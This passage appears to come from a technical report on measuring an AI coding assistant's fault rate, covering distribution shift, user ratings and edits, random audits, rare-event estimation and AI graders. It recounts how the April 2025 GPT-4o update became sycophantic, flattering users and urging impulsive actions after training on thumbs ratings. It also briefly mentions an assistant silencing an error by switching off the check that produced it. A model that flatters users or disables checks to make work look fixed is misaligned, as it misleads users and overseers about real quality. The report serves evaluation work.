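In practice, different models can share many of the same errors. Across 15 models with downloadable weights, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)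 found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

Repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree has a similar weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, so the figure is weak evidence about current tools, but a model can clearly repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. Agreement and correctness did rise together in every comparison, though weakly.

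Comparing two models' answers can reveal errors they share, even when the right answers are unknown. Suppose both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also "61 is larger than 72". The statements cannot both be true, so the models share at least one error. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher minimum can be established from the answers alone. The true number can be far higher, because two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one make the same errors without contradicting themselves.

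### Why no method works for every change

Return to the requests of kinds A and B. The mix has moved to 50/50, and reweighting gives an accuracy of 85%. Now suppose that a library update has also made half of the formerly correct A answers wrong. Accuracy on kind A falls from 95% to 47.5%, and overall accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 47.5\% + 0.5 \times 75\% = 61.25\%$$

The update changes neither the programmers' requests nor the assistant's suggestions and confidence. Reweighting still gives 85%, so it misses 237,500 faulty suggestions a month. ATC and D3M would also give the same results as before. The company could discover the problem by checking a few dozen new A answers, because more than half would be wrong, but that check requires knowing the right answers.

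Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the company has perfect knowledge of the old requests with their right answers, $p_{\text{old}}(x, y)$, and of the new mix of requests, $p_{\text{new}}(x)$. Without further assumptions about the model, this information determines the model's accuracy on new data if and only if it also determines the new relation between requests and right answers, $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$. Estimating accuracy in general is therefore as hard as finding the best possible way to answer the new requests.

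The first half of the proof is that if only one relation between requests and right answers fits the available information, anyone can compute the model's error from it. The second half is that if two different relations fit, then for some requests a particular answer is more likely to be right under the first relation than under the second. A model that gives exactly those answers wherever the relations differ is more accurate under the first relation. The available information is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the model's accuracy. With pandas, the first relation might be that the two-step form works and the second that it doesn't. An assistant that always uses this form would be entirely right under the first and entirely wrong under the second.

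The proof uses a model chosen to suit the argument. With a different model, two relations could give the same accuracy if gains on some requests happened to offset losses on others. But the library update shows that the same problem can occur with an ordinary tool.

A corollary follows: no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier whose inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each right answer. The share of inputs from each curve changes, and the new inputs fit both input drift and label shift, but the two assumptions generally lead to different error rates. (They say this holds for every classifier. There are exceptions, such as a classifier that divides two equally common classes exactly halfway between the curves, but the corollary needs only one case where the answers differ.)

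The tool for code changes shows the same thing with simpler numbers. It used to flag 8.6% of changes and now flags 15.2%. Assuming label shift, its error rate came out at 8%. Assuming input drift, flagged changes have become more common, but the tool's verdicts are still wrong for about 21% of flagged changes and 3.5% of unflagged ones. Its error rate is then 0.152 × 21% + 0.848 × 3.5%, or about 6.2%. The same rise in flags therefore gives the company two estimates, and the unchecked data give no reason to prefer either.

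Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrate the problem on data from a music-streaming service. A model predicts which users won't renew their subscriptions, partly from how much they listen. In one scenario, users really listen less. In another, half the users are recorded as not listening at all, though their habits haven't changed, because the software failed to combine two tables correctly (a failed join). Leest and colleagues compare reweighting with optimal transport, which pairs new cases with old ones and carries over the old outcomes. Optimal transport suits a recording fault because the outcomes haven't changed. The table shows each method's average error in estimating F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1.

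| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method does well on the change it suits but worse than no method on the other. When both changes happened together, the company would have done best to assume that nothing had changed.

### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

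Despite the impossibility result, some methods can estimate accuracy by adding an assumption. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow the right answers and a few features to change together, provided that all other features keep their old relation to them. For example, defects could become more common in mobile apps and rarer in websites, as long as a defective mobile change still looks the way it used to. If the remaining features differ enough between the possible cases, the new requests are enough to determine the new accuracy. On real data, their method cut estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But the estimate depends on this assumption, which the company can't confirm from the new requests alone.

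Leest and colleagues propose replacing some of the guesswork with logs of what each step of the software did, such as whether a join succeeded. Any fault can then be reproduced on old cases with known answers. Suppose the log shows that an update stopped the editor from attaching the open file to 30% of requests. The company can remove the file from 30% of its old checked requests, run the assistant on them again, and see how many more suggestions are faulty. It can also reweight the old requests to match the new mix. Leest and colleagues found that treating faults and changes in the mix separately generally improved the estimates, but their main experiments assumed that the company had already identified every such fault.

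### How close are the estimates in practice?

The best argument for these methods is that real changes often fit their assumptions closely enough. In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested ATC with the entropy score and rescaled probabilities. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the other methods. Its error was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and 2.7 on satellite images. It did much worse when familiar categories had unfamiliar members, as when a model trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. On two such tests it was off by 11 and 18 points, though the other methods were worse.

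ATC did less well in a more recent comparison. In June 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested ten methods on 18 groups of image tests. Two versions of ATC had an average error of about 8.5 points, while COTT, which is based on optimal transport, had 6.7. Their own method, FRAP, had 6.5, though it was the most accurate on only 6 of the 18 groups. FRAP merges the model's probabilities with those of a general-purpose image model and measures how well the original model matches the result. When Li and colleagues replaced the general-purpose model's answers with random ones, FRAP's average error was 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC, so the general-purpose model's knowledge can't explain all of FRAP's success.

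An average error of 6.5 points would be too large for the coding assistant, whose fault rate is usually 5% and rose by only 2 points after the move to Rust. Many of the image tests involve severe changes, so the error would probably be smaller for a mild change. It is hard to know how much smaller, because nearly all this evidence comes from tools that sort things into classes.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, extended the idea to tools that turn questions into database queries, which is closer to writing code. Their system learns from the known accuracy of many models on many altered data sets, then predicts a new model's accuracy on unchecked data. These predictions are useful only if the new model and the new change in the data resemble the earlier ones. A company might settle for ranking its slices from most to least accurate, but *Can We Reliably Rank Model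 Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) found that even this was reliable only when accuracy varied widely and the predicted errors matched the real ones.

Past success also doesn't show which method to use next. On tests with handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues found that ATC was off by about 3 points and a simpler method, based on the change in average confidence, by about 15. Li and colleagues, using a different network and models from several stages of training, found the reverse, with ATC off by 10 to 14 points and the simpler method by 2. Garg and colleagues also tried adjusting the simpler method to fit known shifts. On categories with unfamiliar members, the adjustment cut its average error from 24 points to 13, but ATC was off by 10 without any adjustment.

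The test collections also leave out the kind of change that did the most damage in the example, a library update that turns right answers into wrong ones. Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct label, and Pham and colleagues rewrite queries in ways that preserve their meaning. A method can therefore do well on all of these tests and still miss such an update. If reweighting has given accurate estimates through ten changes in the mix of requests, the company has learned that the right answers stayed much the same through those ten, but it has to check some new answers to find out whether they also did through the eleventh.

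## What do user ratings, edits and complaints reveal?

Programmers check some of the assistant's new suggestions every day by using them, and the company can collect their reactions at almost no cost. Explicit feedback is a rating or report that a user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is what the company infers from behaviour, such as accepting a suggestion or asking for it again.

| Signal | What it records | How it can mislead |
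|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A user's opinion of one reply | Few users rate anything, and some are wrong |
| Written report | A user's description of a problem | Users report only what they notice and think worth the effort |
| Acceptance | A programmer put the suggestion into a file | Acceptance often comes before anyone runs the code |
| Survival | The code is still there after a set time | Perhaps nobody has looked at it |
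| Retry | The user asked again | The user may have changed their mind |
| Frustration or correction in a prompt | The user's mood or objection | The reply may have been correct |

### Accepted code and surviving code

The share of suggestions that users accept is easy to measure, but a company can raise it without making its tool more useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose an assistant offers ten-line functions and programmers accept 20% of them. If it switches to single lines and programmers accept 40%, the acceptance rate doubles, but the average suggestion adds 0.4 lines instead of 2. GitHub has since added other measures, including the number of characters that users accept and then keep.

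Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a study of tens of thousands of its users in which junior developers were more likely to accept code from its autocomplete, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from its agent. If a customer hires twenty graduates, both acceptance rates could change even though the tool has stayed the same.

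Code survival is a stricter test than acceptance because it gives programmers time to run the code and find problems. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe Cursor's measure of this, the "Keep Rate": the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. They treat a low rate as a sign that users had to repair the agent's work or send it back to the agent.

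A high rate is harder to interpret. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. They found that 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. The share was 55.9% when people and agents wrote the committed code together, and 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of it. Yet an automatic scanner found that the vibe-coded commits introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line as the jointly written ones. A company that looked only at how much code survived would have ranked the vibe-coded work higher. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The comparison can't settle which explanation is right, partly because the two kinds of session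 may also have involved different kinds of project.

Survival also varies widely between projects. In one project that Rahman and colleagues studied, programmers later modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the lines that people had written. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, although the first comes from only 30 lines. The researchers advise comparing AI code only with human code from the same project, measured in the same way. One reason this matters is that survival partly reflects how actively people work on a file. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code and found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether someone would modify an agent's code than the code itself was.

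### Ratings, retries and frustration

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) compared ratings with a less direct signal, the tone of developers' next messages. The researchers studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant in Google's internal programming environment, over nine weeks in spring 2025. They randomly sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests, from a pool of more than 10,000 users. These developers sent about 36,000 prompts but used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons only about 200 times, in 0.6% of interactions.

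A follow-up prompt often contains a reaction to the previous answer, such as "Thanks, that fixed the build error". Nam and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rate each follow-up on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The method covered about 83% of prompts, because the first prompt in a conversation has no previous answer to react to. The model rated about 7% of all prompts as negative and about 1% as positive, which together is more than 13 times as many signals as users gave through the buttons.

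To check the classifier, two of the researchers labelled 50 prompts from each category by hand. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier matched their final label for 75% of these prompts (85% of the negative ones, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones). The figure for neutral prompts matters a lot, because about three quarters of all prompts were classed as neutral. If the researchers saw a reaction in every neutral prompt where they disagreed with the classifier, it missed reactions in about 19% of all prompts, more than twice as many as it found.

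The sentiment scores were somewhat related to what users thought. In the 32 cases with both a thumb and a clear sentiment, the two agreed more often than expected by chance. Developers who sounded unhappy in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to use the tool in the next four, though the correlation was only 0.15. But Nam and colleagues set out to measure satisfaction, which they warn can differ from correctness. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake.

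A prompt can be hard to interpret when it contains a pasted error message. Heule and Katz, whose company also has a language model judge users' replies, call a pasted stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) a reliable sign that the agent failed. Nam and colleagues found that their classifier often mistook pasted errors for negative sentiment, so they removed the error text and classified only what the developer had written. Both choices are reasonable, because the error may come from the assistant's last suggestion or may be the next problem the developer wants help with.

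Retries are similarly ambiguous. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who develop software with AI, 88.8% said they at least occasionally varied the wording of a prompt without knowing what helped. Some of those retries must follow bad answers, but someone reading the log can't tell them from experiments with the wording.

The measured rate of complaints also depends heavily on how a complaint is defined. Baumann and colleagues counted corrections, rejections and reports of failure, however politely worded, and found that Claude Code users objected to or interrupted the agent on about half of their prompts. Nam and colleagues classified only 7% of prompts as negative. The tools and users differed as well, but a search for anger alone would miss many objections. Anthropic may use such a search, since leaked source code for Claude Code appears to scan prompts for signs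 of frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

Similar problems appear outside programming. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS, whose users mostly came to compare models. They labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini, when asked to identify the feedback, found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but a company that uses such a classifier needs to know how much feedback it misses.

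Even praise can point to a failure. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. A programmer might likewise thank the coding assistant for removing an error message when it had only switched off the check that produced the message.

### Faults that users overlook

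Users can't complain about faults they haven't noticed. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs. These answers rely on memory and leave out bugs nobody has found, so we can't tell from them what share of faults people overlook.

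In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each programmer judged ten assertions, each for a different function. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

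One of the incorrect assertions shows why this is difficult. The function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion checks for such a pair but compares only numbers with different values. If the list contains only two 3s, the function correctly returns "yes" and the assertion wrongly raises an error. AI-written explanations did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. Poor explanations lowered their accuracy compared with good ones, and raised their confidence compared with no explanation.

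The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, but the finding is about people. If newer models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones could well be harder to spot. The participants also had an advantage over ordinary users because their only task was to look for errors. But ordinary users can run the code, which exposes some faults that are hard to see by reading.

The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment also rejected 26% of the correct assertions, which shows that objections can be mistaken. If users judged the assistant's million suggestions at the same rates, they would reject 24,500 faulty ones and 247,000 good ones, and only 9% of their objections would be right. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, which may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users. But even a small rate of mistaken objections produces many of them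 when good suggestions greatly outnumber faulty ones.

Some code gets no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations working on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a review. For accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests, the rate was below 30%. For other users of AI, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for pull requests without detectable AI use, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap.

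In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users stay silent when an AI fails. They had an AI model label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found a failure in 63%. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were clearly visible, and the rest were mixed. Two AI models agreed on 94% of the labels, but this is limited reassurance because models can share errors.

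Most of the conversations behind the 79% figure contained only one message from the user, so the user had no chance to object within the conversation. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Of the ten most common topics, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, probably because it is often obvious when code is broken. Potts and Sudhof also used newer models to generate new replies to 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. The great majority of failures were still invisible, but that is not very informative, because the original users never saw the new replies and couldn't have complained about them.

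### The same ratings with twice the faults

Suppose the coding assistant's users notice 40% of its faulty suggestions. They give a thumbs down to 3% of the faulty suggestions they notice and a thumbs up to 0.55% of all other suggestions, including the faulty ones they miss. With 50,000 faulty suggestions in the month, the company receives 600 thumbs down and 5,390 thumbs up. Users have therefore rated 0.6% of suggestions, the same share as at Google.

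Now let the fault rate double to 10%, while the share of faults that users notice falls to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of faults noticed | 40% | 20% |
| Faults noticed | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Thumbs down | 600 | 600 |
| Thumbs up | 5,390 | 5,390 |

The company's dashboard looks identical in both months. This could happen if a new model wrote neater code with subtler mistakes, or if customers began merging suggestions without reading them.

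The reason is clear from the formulas. Let $N$ be the number of suggestions, $r$ the fault rate, $n$ the share of faults that users notice, $d$ the share of noticed faults that they rate down, and $u$ the share of all other suggestions that they rate up. Then

$$\text{downs} = N\,r\,n\,d \qquad\qquad \text{ups} = N\,(1 - r\,n)\,u$$

The fault rate $r$ appears only in the product $rn$, which is 2% in both months. Even if the company knew $d$ and $u$ exactly, it could work out that users had noticed faults in 2% of suggestions, but not how many faults they had missed. As with the pop-up survey described earlier, collecting ten times as many responses wouldn't help.

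About 10% of the ratings are negative in each month. As an estimate of the fault rate, that is double the true figure before the change and correct only by coincidence after it. Users also give positive ratings to about 165 faulty suggestions in the first month and 440 in the second.

Would it help if every rating were correct? Suppose the company has 6,000 correct ratings for its million suggestions, 600 of them negative. It then knows that 600 suggestions are faulty and 5,400 are good, but it knows nothing about the other 994,000. If all of those are good, the fault rate is at its lowest, and if all are faulty, it is at its highest:

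$$\frac{600}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.06\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{600 + 994{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 99.46\%$$

The ratings alone don't rule out a fault rate near 99%, though nobody believes it is that high. The range of possible fault rates is as wide as the share of suggestions that nobody rated, so users would have to rate 99% of suggestions to narrow it to one percentage point. Any tighter estimate needs an assumption about the unrated suggestions. For example, if they are on average no worse than the rated ones, the fault rate is at most 10%. That assumption is plausible when unhappy users are the most likely to respond, but it fails if most faults go unnoticed. A random audit avoids the problem because the company, rather than its users, chooses which suggestions to check.

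Ratings are more useful for spotting a sudden change, provided that users' habits stay the same. If a normal month brings 600 thumbs down, chance variation is only about 24 either way, so a jump to 900 straight after an update would be a good reason to investigate. But a larger thumbs-down button or an influx of new customers could also cause that jump, since different groups of users give feedback at different rates.

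### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a serious problem with user feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was handled, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably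 made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

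OpenAI's favourable A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. Training had rewarded the model for the kind of replies that users give a thumbs up, and the tests also used thumbs ratings as one of their measures. A good score therefore partly reflected successful training, and OpenAI couldn't use it to judge whether rewarding those replies was sensible.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Over the weekend it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

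User feedback helped cause the problem and then helped reveal it. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the contributions of ratings, written complaints and its own staff's impressions, so we can only guess why the signals after launch were more informative. One likely reason is that average ratings and individual complaints contain different information. Most people may enjoy a flattering answer while a few explain what is wrong with it, and a release to hundreds of millions of people produces far more of those explanations than a small test does. Time may also have mattered. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

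OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to block a launch if testers' impressions are negative, even when A/B test results are good. Companies that retrain their tools on user ratings risk the same feedback loop, in which the tool learns to please the people whose ratings are meant to check it.

### Corrections that AI graders miss

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could help a model improve its replies, with mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite LMSYS replies to take account of users' criticism. An automatic scoring model rated these rewrites above replies written from scratch only 48% of the time, even when it was given the criticism. This suggests that complaints contain little useful information.

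Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the grading is at fault. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model insert errors. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without simulated feedback that explained the error. The larger model fixed the error in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without it. Feedback raised the smaller model's success rate by about 32 percentage points. Telling the larger model only that something was wrong raised its success rate by about 3 points.

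Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. They then selected the cases where only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had an AI grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pick the better of the two replies. On the real complaints, it picked the corrected reply in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Ties counted as failures, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from random choice.

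The figures for real conversations are also rather uncertain, because they depend on another AI judgement about which replies had fixed the problem. Its agreement with people was weak (kappa 0.24). On the artificial errors, where the right correction was known, the kappa was 0.81. On those errors, the grader chose the corrected reply in only 54.6% of the larger model's cases, compared with 80.9% of the smaller model's, which mostly involved easier errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that models have trouble judging corrections they couldn't have made themselves. If so, users can supply information that neither the assistant nor its grader has, such as what they wanted or what happened when they ran the code.

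Not every complaint identifies a fault, though. When the researchers filtered the real complaints, only 48% contained something that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were personal, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The number of complaints is therefore a poor estimate of the fault rate, although reading them can be a good way to find out what is wrong.

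User comments can reveal rare faults that rating totals and random samples miss. Suppose a library update makes 1,000 of the assistant's million suggestions crash. Every affected programmer notices, and 3% give a thumbs down and a short explanation. Monthly thumbs-down ratings rise from 600 to 630, which could easily be chance, but thirty comments naming the same library would stand out. A random sample of 400 suggestions would have a 67% chance of containing none of the 1,000. If the same suggestions returned slightly wrong totals instead of crashing, the company might receive no comments.

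## How much can be learned by checking a sample of outputs?

Suppose the company pays experienced programmers to check a random sample of suggestions from the month's log. This avoids the selection problem of user ratings, but it takes a lot of labour. If a careful check takes ten minutes, 1,000 checks take about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one full-time reviewer.

The company can sample only the suggestions it can read. If 40% of customers let it see their code, a random sample estimates the fault rate for those customers, and the rate for the other 60% may be different.

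### From a sample to a fault rate

With the 400 reviews in the earlier example, the 95% interval was 5% plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. If reviewers check 1,000 suggestions and find 50 faulty, the margin falls to 1.35 points, or between 36,500 and 63,500 faults in a month of one million suggestions. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews, and a margin of half a point takes about 7,300 reviews. The total number of suggestions hardly affects the margin, so 1,000 reviews would give practically the same precision for a hundred million suggestions a month as for one million.

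Detecting a change takes more reviews, because both months' estimates are uncertain. To tell a fault rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, the company needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

reviews in each month. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. A rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 reviews a month and a rise to 7% about 2,200. A rise to 6%, which means 10,000 extra faults a month, takes about 8,150, or eight full-time reviewers. If the company wants to compare two versions of its model, it can save effort by running both on the same requests and reviewing only the suggestions that differ.

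### When reviewers find no faults

Some faults are rare but serious, such as code that deletes a customer's data. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random suggestions and find no such fault. If the true rate is $r$, the probability of a clean sample of $n$ suggestions is $(1-r)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

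The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-r)$ is about $-r$ when $r$ is small. For 3,000 reviews the limit is 0.1%, so the assistant could still be producing 1,000 of these faults a month, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. *R-BED* (2026) calculates from the exact formula that showing a rate is below 10% takes 29 clean trials, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

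A sample with no faults can still be strong evidence for a lower fault rate if the rates being compared are fairly high. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares how likely the same result is under two possible rates. Finding no faults in 520 tests is about 14 times as likely if the fault occurs in 0.5% of outputs as if it occurs in 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Even a single fault in 520 tests favours 0.5% over 1%, because at 1% we would expect about five.

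Kaur also shows why it helps to test where a fault is likely to appear. For example, a test might provoke the fault 90% of the time in a tool with a serious problem and 10% of the time in one without it. A single clean run of this test would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean random prompts do in the 0.1% case. These rates are invented, and a company would have to find out how well its own test separates good tools from bad ones. A targeted test also can't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

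Engineers met the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Someone with no other knowledge of it should put the chance of another $t$ hours without failure at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so there is an even chance that it will run for as long again. To expect a billion hours with even odds, one would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Evidence about the developer helps less than one might hope. If all ten of a firm's earlier products met the standard, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a 92% chance. The tests must also represent real use, which is difficult when users keep changing what they ask for.

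In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. A coding assistant can also process old requests quickly, but somebody has to decide whether each suggestion is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking outputs can take much longer than running the program.

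Few coding assistants need aircraft-level reliability, such as a failure rate of one in a billion. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying that rate would take about three billion runs without a failure, or 250 years of the assistant's traffic.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

A language model can give many different answers to the same request, so a request that gets a harmless answer today may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each test request, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer. They then use the ten riskiest requests in the test to forecast how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set would be.

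The forecast relies on a regular pattern in how the highest risk grows with the number of requests, so it can predict failures even if the test set produced none. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a $10^{-3}$ chance. The tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of $10^{-1.5}$, or about 3%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of $10^{-0.75}$, or about 18%.

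Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest request were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts this rough can serve as a warning but can't show how many failures to expect, because a forecast of 100 could mean 10 or 1,000. The method also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, and a forecast based on ten requests depends a lot on which ones were in the test.

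Other methods make the failure more common during the test, then correct the estimate for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a second model that is more prone to the failure. If that model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as 1/1,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do without a second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many answers, pause at intervals, and concentrate on the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure.

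These estimates can be too low, which is the most dangerous way for them to be wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing methods can estimate zero for very rare failures, or be consistently too high or too low. A company couldn't easily tell whether an estimate of zero meant that the model was safe or that the search had failed. The company also needs an automatic way to recognise the failure. That would be easy for code that turns off security checks with a known setting, but hard for code that returns a slightly wrong total.

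### AI graders and their errors

An AI grader, a model that judges the tool's outputs in place of a person, could check all million suggestions every month. Two numbers describe its mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty suggestions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good suggestions that it passes. (Some papers swap the terms because they treat a correct answer as the thing to detect.)

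Suppose the assistant has improved and only 1% of its million suggestions are faulty. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 8,000 of the 10,000 faulty suggestions and 29,700 of the 990,000 good ones. In total it flags 3.77% of suggestions, nearly four times the true fault rate, and about four in five of those flags are wrong.

If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can correct for them with the same equation that gave the share of defective code changes under label shift. Let $q$ be the flagged share, $S_e$ the sensitivity and $S_p$ the specificity. Then $q = S_e r + (1-S_p)(1-r)$, and solving for the fault rate gives

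$$r = \frac{q + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1} = \frac{0.0377 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = 1\%$$

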